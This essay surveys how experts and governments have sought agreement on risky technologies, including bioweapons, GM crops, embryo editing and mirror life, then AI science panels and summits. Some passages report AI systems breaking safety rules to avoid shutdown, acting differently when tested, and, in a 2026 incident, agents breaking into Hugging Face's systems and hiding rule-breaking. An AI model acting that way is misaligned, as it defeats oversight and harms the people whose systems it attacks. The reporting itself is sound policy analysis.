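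The Biological Weapons Convention was broad enough on paper, but the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, was building the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

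The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up America's biological weapons, looked into the outbreak during the 1980s and found the official story plausible. Despite his expertise, he could not establish the basic facts until 1992, when the government let his team work in the city after Russia's president had admitted the truth. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

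Mistrust also helped keep the Soviet program going. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later recalled assuming the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites on an exchange of visits and saw no weapons program.

Verification is much harder for germs than for missiles, because the same fermentation tanks can produce a vaccine or anthrax. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol under which countries would declare relevant sites and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose defense research and companies' trade secrets. The first argument was serious, because inspectors could easily have missed a small hidden laboratory. But many American allies thought imperfect inspections would at least make cheating more difficult and expensive. The United States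 had no other system to offer, and the talks collapsed.

Governments have not replaced the protocol since. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and in September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance with it. When the working group met in Geneva on December 7, 2026, Guterres said that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Governments also have not settled how broad the problem is. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that they must also plan for attacks on agriculture and equipment.

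The ban still has some force. As Imperiale and Casadevall note, 188 countries have joined the treaty, and there is no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, because germs are also unreliable weapons that can infect the attacker's own side. Everyone knows that everyone has condemned these weapons, so the norm is common knowledge, but whether everyone obeys it is not.

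### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans on a large scale in 1996, and European governments soon stopped approving new GM crops. Official scientific bodies in the US and Europe largely agreed about the risk. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food safety in 2016.

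The United States and the EU started with different grounds for regulating modified crops. American regulators look mainly at the product, so a modified soybean that closely resembles an ordinary one raises few concerns, whereas EU law requires special approval for any crop made by gene splicing because of the process used.

Europeans also had less reason to trust official reassurance. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. GM soybeans arrived in European shops later that year. The early GM crops resisted insects or weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies, many of them American. European shoppers got no benefit, so even a very small risk seemed not worth taking.

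Governments wrote both attitudes into international law. Under the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, an exporter needs the importing country's consent before first shipping modified seeds for planting, and the importer may refuse even if the science is uncertain. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) require restrictions on food and crops to be based on a scientific assessment of the risk. Negotiators could not agree which rules should prevail, so the preamble says that the protocol does not change countries' rights under other treaties, but also that it is not subordinate to those treaties.

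The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO in 2003 and largely won in 2006. The judges found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and six member states had banned particular GM crops without a proper risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already reviewed those crops and found no grounds for a ban. The judges did not rule on whether GM crops were safe, and they did not apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

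The ruling did little to change what European farmers grew. Under trade law, the case depended on whether Europe had evidence of danger, but many Europeans objected to GM crops for other reasons, such as corporate control of seeds. In 2015 the EU acknowledged this by letting its members ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half of them did.

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) ran into the same difficulty. It grew out of consultations that the World Bank and the UN's food agency began in 2002, after discussions about the science of GM crops. It borrowed much of its design from the IPCC, which its director, Robert Watson, had chaired. About 400 experts wrote it, overseen by a board of 30 government representatives and 30 representatives of companies, farmers' groups and other organizations.

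The experts' question widened from what was known about GM crops to how agricultural knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty and protect the environment. The answer to this broader question depends far more on what people value. IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009) acknowledges that people with different worldviews can interpret the same evidence differently. It describes two such interpretations of biotechnology: one holds that excessive regulation keeps useful crops from the poor, and the other that private companies control the technology and steer research away from what the poor need.

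The agrochemical companies left before the end. Their trade body, CropLife International, complained that the draft did not reflect its members' views (Adam, 2008). *Deserting the hungry?* (2008), an editorial in Nature, argued that Monsanto and Syngenta were wrong to leave, since most agricultural scientists already accepted that biotechnology alone could not end hunger.

In April 2008, 58 governments approved IAASTD's global summary in Johannesburg, while Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it. IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary* records objections to a companion text. Canada asked for more "balanced and objective analysis" of some claims, and China and the United States called the whole biotechnology section unbalanced. That section reported yield gains of 10–33% in some places and declines in others.

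Commercial interest made agreement harder, but it does not predict which countries signed. Australia, Canada and the United States had also worked together to weaken the Cartagena Protocol, which suggests that exporters' interests contributed to the split. But Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, which grew and exported large amounts of GM soy, all approved the summary. China also approved it, despite its objection.

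### Editing human embryos

CRISPR, a tool that scientists adapted for gene editing in 2012, made it far easier to change DNA at a chosen spot. If a doctor edits an early embryo, the child will carry the change and can pass it on. *Trust in Science* points out that scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal talks, then a published call for restraint, then a large conference.

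The first international summit on human gene editing met in Washington in December 2015, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the hosts. Its organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. Unlike safety, which is a question of fact, the second condition concerned priorities, and nobody specified whose consensus would count or how to recognize it.

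In November 2018, just before the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some had urged him to stop, but none had warned the public.

The reaction was swift and strong, including in China, where more than 120 scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. For at least seven years after the twins' birth was announced, no other scientist publicly claimed to have repeated the work. The norm did not stop He Jiankui or make his confidants speak out, but it led to his punishment and probably deterred others.

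However, the norm against making gene-edited babies is only a norm against doing so now. The organizers of the second summit suggested working out a path towards clinical trials. In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called instead for a moratorium. The third summit, in 2023, called the practice unacceptable "at this time".

People who think editing embryos is always wrong and people who think it is only premature can both support these statements. Evidence that editing had become safe could end their agreement, because only the second group would then want to allow it. Private investment may bring that evidence sooner. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

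### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

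Some scientists used to be excited about making a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a US government grant to work towards one. Then she and others asked immunologists and ecologists what such a cell would do if it escaped, and the answers alarmed them. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely detect a mirror one. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. A mirror bacterium could also live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, despite the objection that it would starve because most of its potential food would have the wrong handedness.

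In December 2024 Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should make them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Adamala gave up her own work on them. A year later agreement was nearly complete. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who had joined in the warning, said that "pretty much everyone" considers mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

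The scientists gave up relatively little by agreeing, because no company sells mirror organisms and few careers depended on building one. Their evidence was entirely theoretical, as the evidence on ozone had been in 1974, and they could not test the worst case without creating the danger.

Scientists find it harder to agree on where research should stop. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would let drug companies produce these molecules cheaply, but building one would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. A chemist who wants the drugs and a biologist who worries about mirror cells can therefore disagree about whether to build the ribosome, even if they agree completely about mirror bacteria.

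Research bodies have moved faster than governments. Scientists discussed mirror life at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. In November 2026, RAND, the American research institute that published Glickstein's guide, still described the policy discussions as "emerging". The guide is meant to give those discussions a common factual basis, a task that AI panels took on only after companies had released their products. Existing rules may also fit artificial cells badly, and mirror cells would be an extreme example. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that many of these rules rely on lists of known organisms and DNA sequences, which don't suit artificial cells.

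### What was missing?

| Case | What people agreed on | What divided them | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Containment should match the risk | How large the risk was | Evidence, until about 1980 |
| Biological weapons | No country should have them | Whether others were cheating | Trust, and a means of checking |
| GM crops | Among official scientific bodies, that approved crops are about as safe as others | Who benefits, and how much doubt to accept | Shared values, with commercial interests adding to the dispute |
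| Embryo editing | It is too early | Whether it could ever be right | Shared values |
| Mirror life | Nobody should build a mirror bacterium | Which research to stop | Evidence of where the danger begins |

More research was the right way to settle disagreement only about recombinant DNA, and perhaps about part of the mirror life problem. An expert panel could not have told the United States whether the Soviet Union was making anthrax, or told French voters how much to mind American companies owning seeds.

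Commercial interest was only part of the reason, but it made the timing of attempts to agree matter a great deal. The scientists at Asilomar met when there was almost no biotechnology industry. The US Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms in June 1980, and Congress let universities own patents on federally funded inventions later that year. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says that researchers then discussed their work less openly, and doubts that anyone could repeat the meeting today.

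AI resembles several of these cases. Tests can settle some disputes about what a model can do, as experiments did for recombinant DNA. But a government that secretly trains a dangerous model would be about as hard to catch as one that produces anthrax in a vaccine plant. AI companies also already have far more money at stake than seed companies did in 1996. Agreement will probably be easiest to reach on abilities that no company sells yet and no army relies on.

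## What have the scientific panels on AI agreed on?

Governments now get scientific assessments of AI from two international sources, the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. Both conclude that AI is improving quickly and that nobody can reliably test or control the most capable systems. They leave open how fast the improvement will continue and how it will affect jobs.

### An IPCC for AI

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC. The United States declined to join at first because it feared regulation that would slow its companies. By the time it joined in 2020, the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group whose experts ran separate projects instead of writing regular assessments.

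The idea of an AI equivalent of the IPCC returned after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for one in the *Financial Times*. Two weeks later the governments at Bletchley instead chose a smaller and faster project, and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a report on the state of the science.

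In August 2024, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could do all of this work. They wanted the UN to lead frequent, broad assessments in which every country had a voice, while independent scientists kept writing deeper reports on the dangers of advanced AI. In September, the UN's advisory group on AI recommended a scientific panel, and governments promised one in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement. The world now has roughly the two-track design the researchers proposed, though the two tracks share more people than they may have had in mind.

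### How the AI Safety Report is written

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on January 29, 2025, in time for that year's summit in Paris, according to Wikipedia's *International AI Safety Report*. Because a year was too long to wait for the next edition, the team issued two short updates, one on new capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

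The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. According to the report, a team of more than 30 drafted the text, and specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of advisers nominated by governments. The writers decided which comments to accept. The advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the chair had ultimate responsibility for the result. A government could therefore object to a sentence through its adviser but, unlike at the IPCC, could not block it.

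Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out.

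The American withdrawal can't have changed the content much, because nine of the writers worked at American universities, including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who considers AI a normal technology. Another writer, Tom Davidson, studies how AI might rapidly improve itself, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was an informal reviewer. People who disagree sharply about AI's future therefore contributed to the same account of its current state. But their participation is weak evidence that they agree with the text, since it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair.

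### Firm on the present, open on the future

On several subjects Bengio and colleagues made a firm statement and left a closely related question open:

| Subject | Firm finding | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI kept improving in 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and working alone | Whether progress to 2030 will slow, continue or speed up |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to states use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
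| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far, with some signs of lower demand for junior workers in exposed jobs such as writing | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
| Biological weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop people who want such weapons |

The firm findings are about what has already happened, and most of the open questions are about what to expect. The executive summary describes two opposing camps only on jobs, where some economists expect new work to offset losses and others expect much lower employment and wages. The report presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

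The facts went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May 2026, METR measured 3.1 hours. A minister who read the report then would have learned the direction of progress but underestimated current systems by a factor of about six.

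The 2026 edition was also narrower than the first. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because the UN was setting up a panel to cover the rest.

### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel on August 26, 2025, with resolution 79/325. The resolution calls for 40 experts, with no more than two of the same nationality, and for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it.

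More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General chose 40, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts and a Russian. Its members come from 37 countries, including eight in Africa, whereas only three African countries nominated advisers for the AI Safety Report. The wider membership matters because, as the panel noted, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

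The United Nations panel first met on March 3 and published its preliminary report on July 1. The report represents "a broad consensus" of the members, who do not each have to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

This rule allowed an Iranian and an Israeli, or an executive and a human rights scholar, to put their names to one text within four months. It also keeps a single member from weakening a finding. But readers cannot tell whether all 40 members accepted a finding or a dozen disliked it. The panel's mandate includes recording disagreements among scientists, but its report contains no dissenting notes and no count of members for or against any statement. A government that dislikes a finding can easily assume that the members were divided on it.

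### What the UN Panel found

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members were especially worried about agents. They wrote that science offers no guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that AI systems in laboratory tests had already broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Models can also recognize when someone is testing them and may behave differently, which makes tests harder to trust.

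Much of the rest concerns who controls AI and who benefits from it. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. AI works poorly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

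The members listed seven areas in which they could not draw confident conclusions. These included AI's effects on whole economies and on work, its environmental costs, and how much it helps private groups make biological weapons. They also admitted that there is limited evidence on whether existing AI rules work, which is a problem for a body that advises governments on the basis for new rules.

Research on work shows why the evidence does not settle these questions. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others. Studies in Denmark found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Both results may be right, because Denmark has different labor laws, employers and training. A global panel can report both, but it can't average them into a useful answer for other places, such as Nairobi.

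Forecasts of growth are even further apart. In the survey that the panel relied on, researchers asked economists and others to predict American productivity under several assumptions about how fast AI improves. The vast majority of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed the same speed, because people had different views of how companies and workers would respond to the same technology. Agreement on AI's future capabilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

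The panel says nothing about armies because resolution 79/325 limits it to non-military uses of AI. It also left out the military side of chemical and biological misuse. These omissions exclude the uses of AI that rival governments may fear most from one another. But judging by the talks on autonomous weapons, governments might have needed many years to set up a panel with a military mandate.

### The evidence dilemma

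Both groups say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, which can be hard to remove. If they wait for clear evidence, AI may already have caused harm by the time they act.

The dilemma arises because AI advances faster than researchers can study its effects. The UN Panel cited research finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose a government orders an 18-month study of companies that let AI handle one-hour tasks. By the time the study appears, AI will be able to complete tasks about 6 times as long if the slower rate holds, or about 23 times as long if the faster one does. Even an excellent study will describe systems that most companies have stopped using.

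The two groups described the dilemma slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues gave similar weight to the risks of acting too early and waiting too long, and warned that early action could entrench "ineffective interventions". The UN Panel's summary mentioned only the danger that evidence will come too late, although a later chapter acknowledged that governments that decide now will lack a good scientific basis. Bengio and colleagues' version is a better basis for a common understanding because it is acceptable both to people who fear that hasty rules will let a few large companies dominate the industry and to people who fear losing control of AI.

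The dilemma is more serious when a mistake cannot be undone. A parliament can repeal a rule that makes companies report incidents, so passing it early risks little, but a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. So it is reasonable to ask for less evidence before requiring reports than before banning a product, and more evidence of safety before an irreversible release than before one the company can withdraw.

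Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if AI gains a particular ability. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentioned such "if-then" commitments in a foreword to the 2026 AI Safety Report. They would let governments with different forecasts agree now, because a government that thinks a dangerous ability is decades away gives up little by promising to act when AI gains it. The UN Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommended tracking AI systems after their release as well as testing them beforehand.

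### Compared with the IPCC

Neither AI body is an IPCC for AI in the sense that Suleyman and Schmidt proposed:

| | AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | The chair's team recruits writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Scientists whom governments have elected, from nominations |
| Who approves the text? | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line for the summary |
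| How often? | About once a year, with short updates | Once a year, with briefs on urgent subjects | A cycle of six to seven years |
| Access to company data? | No right to it; companies comment on drafts | No right to it; the panel reviews existing research | Rarely needs it for the physical science |

Whether governments must approve a report explains the difference in political weight and most of the difference in speed. Governments heard a briefing on the panel at the General Assembly on June 19 (United Nations, 2026), but they had no vote on the report.

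Access to data may matter more in the long run. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide from a mountain in Hawaii without relying on oil companies, but AI companies hold the most important facts about AI, including what unreleased models can do and how often agents disobey. The UN Panel complained that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It wanted independent testing like that of medicines and aircraft. Until that exists, both panels are reviewing a published record that the companies have partly selected. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November estimate, but neither panel has a right to such access.

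### Who might influence the experts?

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. In his article for the Council, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that too much government involvement makes a panel less credible to scientists, while too little makes it irrelevant to governments.

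According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for influence. The IPCC's experience partly supports both positions, because governments can delay its reports but find its conclusions hard to disown. The UN chose to make the panel independent, and the UN secretariat cannot review or approve its findings. That independence did not win over the United States, which distrusted the UN most and voted against the panel.

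Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large American ones, and he doubts that the panel can escape the companies' influence. Four people out of 40 cannot block a broad consensus, though, and the report's passages on corporate power do not favor the companies. Excluding everyone from industry would also have left the panel with fewer people who know how companies train frontier models. Industry influence is probably a greater danger in what the report leaves out, which outsiders can't check. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the resolution left the panel's procedures vague, which made this influence harder to guard against. At the IPCC, all member governments decide on matters such as conflicts of interest.

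The UK's AI Security Institute supplies much of the AI Safety Report's secretariat, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts. The writers had full discretion over the content, but these ties would give a government suspicious of Britain or of American companies reasons to discount the report.

Salvaggio complains that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. This complaint is also about companies, but it concerns one clause more than the panel's independence.

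### The price of speed

Oweke also points out that the IPCC's long cycle gives reviewers time to find mistakes. The UN Panel had less than four months, and its report contains some mistakes that a slower review would probably have caught.

The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, compares with 1940, and refers only to the United States. An error about productivity is more serious. The main text gives a forecast that AI will contribute 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote on the same forecast gives 1.2% as total productivity growth. Productivity also grows for reasons unrelated to AI, so a finance ministry that mistook total growth for AI's contribution would greatly overestimate what AI was expected to add.

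These mistakes don't affect the panel's main conclusions, and the members called the report preliminary. A perfect assessment published in 2030 would be little help in regulating the AI systems of 2026. But a skeptical government could dismiss the rest of the report over a few such errors. An AI panel could use outside review and a week-long meeting, like the ozone panels, and still keep to a yearly schedule.

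### One chair, and many of the same sources

Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. He is also one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that thinks this fear is exaggerated might suspect that the report and the panel both reflect his opinions.

The texts do not support this. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and the UN Panel wrote far more pages on languages, children, work and disinformation than on catastrophe. The chairs make stronger statements when they speak for themselves. When the panel's report came out, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", and Ressa said that humanity would miss AI's benefits if it stayed on its present course,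 according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Journalists are likely to quote such statements as the panel's findings.

A better reason for concern is that the two bodies are not independent. Two other members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, had been senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. The panel cited that report for several of its main claims, including those about the evidence dilemma and how safety depends on companies' goodwill. Agreement between the two groups therefore counts as somewhat more than one opinion but well short of two. If Bengio's team misread a study in February, the panel could easily have repeated the mistake in July.

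Sharing a chair helps the two groups divide the work and avoid contradicting each other by accident. But the competing teams that Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed for the IPCC would provide a better check. A second team with different leaders could assess loss of control from the same evidence, and governments could see where the two teams disagreed.

### Advice without recommendations

Neither body recommends policies. This can frustrate officials, who may read a hundred pages on risks and still not know what to do. But recommendations would require the experts to decide how to weigh safety against growth, which is a question of priorities. The IAASTD assessment of agriculture lost support when it took on such questions.

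The UN Panel came close to recommending things anyway. Its members wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of platforms as well as the content on them. They also called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for talks between companies, governments and scientists. These statements amount to advice. It may be good advice, but a government that opposes a larger role for the UN will notice that it comes from a UN panel.

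The RAINS model of acid rain showed delegates the consequences of each choice and left the decision to them. An AI panel could similarly estimate how many attacks a reporting rule would reveal, or how much a delay before release would cost, without saying whether either was worthwhile. At present it would struggle to do this because it has so little evidence on whether existing rules work.

### Briefs since July

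The UN Panel can publish short "thematic briefs" between its yearly reports. It released the first on September 21, 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long warned that control could fail if three things came together: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel found all three present in this case (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The most immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the members were more troubled that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it.

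Bengio had named such agents as a key emerging risk at a session in Delhi in February, according to Digital Watch (2026). Even so, the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, though it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

The vocabulary is also still unsettled, as two groups led by the same person have given governments different definitions of loss of control. The AI Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The brief sets a lower threshold, a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. People did stop the agents that summer, so the incident does not meet the first definition. Whether it meets the second depends on what "reliably" means.

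The second brief, in November, covered how poorer countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, which is a priority for them. The panel advised that they can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It found good evidence of benefits from AI designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture. It also suggested that countries test AI in their own languages with native speakers, because safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages than in English, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN).

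The panel's second brief seems too optimistic in saying that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" in this way, in Xinhua's paraphrase. A clinic that uses a simple diagnostic tool avoids the risks of putting a general-purpose agent in charge of patients, but the tool doesn't protect it from criminals abroad who use frontier AI to attack its network. The panel had warned in July that poorer countries are especially exposed to such misuse.

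### Closer on which levels?

The panels have helped most by establishing agreed facts. Experts from rival countries have signed a single description of what AI can do, how concentrated the industry is and how poorly the safeguards work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the findings "independently verified, and impossible to set aside" in a United Nations statement. "Independently verified" is too generous, because the panel reviewed other people's research and ran no tests of its own.

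The two groups have made a little progress on terminology. They define general-purpose AI in nearly the same way, but "loss of control" and "systemic risk" each have two meanings. Bengio and colleagues noted that they use "systemic risk" differently from the EU's AI Act.

Expectations are no closer than before, but officials now have a common range of scenarios to plan for. METR's November estimate has already made the stagnation scenario look unlikely. Neither group has said what evidence would lead it to drop a scenario. The UN Panel could usefully do so in its next yearly report, due before the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

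Neither body ranks the risks, but the UN Panel covered runaway agents, sexual abuse images and mistranslated medical advice in one document and treated them all as serious. A Kenyan official and a British one can each find their main worry in the document, alongside the other's. This is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus.

Even the facts about AI that the panels agree on are not yet close to common knowledge among governments, because no government had to accept them, as governments do with the IPCC's findings. The United States did not approve any of the UN Panel's report, and it voted against appointing the people who wrote it.

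## What have UN meetings and AI summits agreed on?

In several texts accepted almost unanimously, governments have agreed that AI should be safe, respect human rights and benefit every country, but not on which dangers matter most or who should reduce them. In November 2026, governments were divided even over a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing AI.

### Four texts that nearly everyone accepted

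In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organization, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The United States was not then a member. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the computers, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The two rivals co-sponsored each other's resolutions. The Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology, followed in September.

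The Assembly adopted its three texts without a vote. This means only that no government objected strongly enough to stop them. Russia, for example, distanced itself from the compact after failing to amend the larger pact that contained it.

| Text | Main risks mentioned | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Bias, discrimination, exclusion, mass surveillance, social scoring | What counts as AI, or as mass surveillance |
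| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Discrimination, false information, loss of privacy, accidents, malicious use | Which systems pose "undue risks" to human rights |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | A widening gap between rich and poor countries | How much help rich countries owe, and who pays |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | New risks to humanity, some not yet fully known | Which risks, and who should reduce them |

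UNESCO's recommendation is the oldest of these texts and in one respect goes furthest, because members agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behavior). China accepted this although it runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. It could do so because the recommendation is not binding and each government decides for itself what counts as mass surveillance.

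None of the four texts describes a loss of control, though the smaller group of governments at Bletchley had mentioned "issues of control" in 2023. The vocabulary has not become much more exact since then. At a meeting in New York in February 2026, diplomats and experts complained that countries still had no shared definition of "harm", no common safety thresholds and no common way to evaluate systems, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

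### From safety to action to impact

The summits after Bletchley attracted more and more signatories, while their stated subject moved away from danger:

| Summit | Theme | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
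| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | About 90 countries and organizations | Signed | Signed |

Ministers in Seoul agreed on the most specific account of AI's dangers of any of these meetings. They recognized that a frontier system could cause severe harm by evading human oversight, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds for such risks before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu, promised to set their own.

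The governments in Paris did not agree on any thresholds. Their statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered access, jobs and energy more than catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little to address national security.

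A year later the United States signed the Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and every other member of the G7 group of rich democracies (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the United States still "totally" rejected global rules. He welcomed the summits' progression from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

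The summits gained signatures partly by giving up content, but the hosts also invited more countries each time, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The United States and China showed in Delhi that they can still endorse the same nonbinding text, but we can infer little from their signatures about what either country expects from AI or fears most.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue was different because every UN member had the right to attend. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them.

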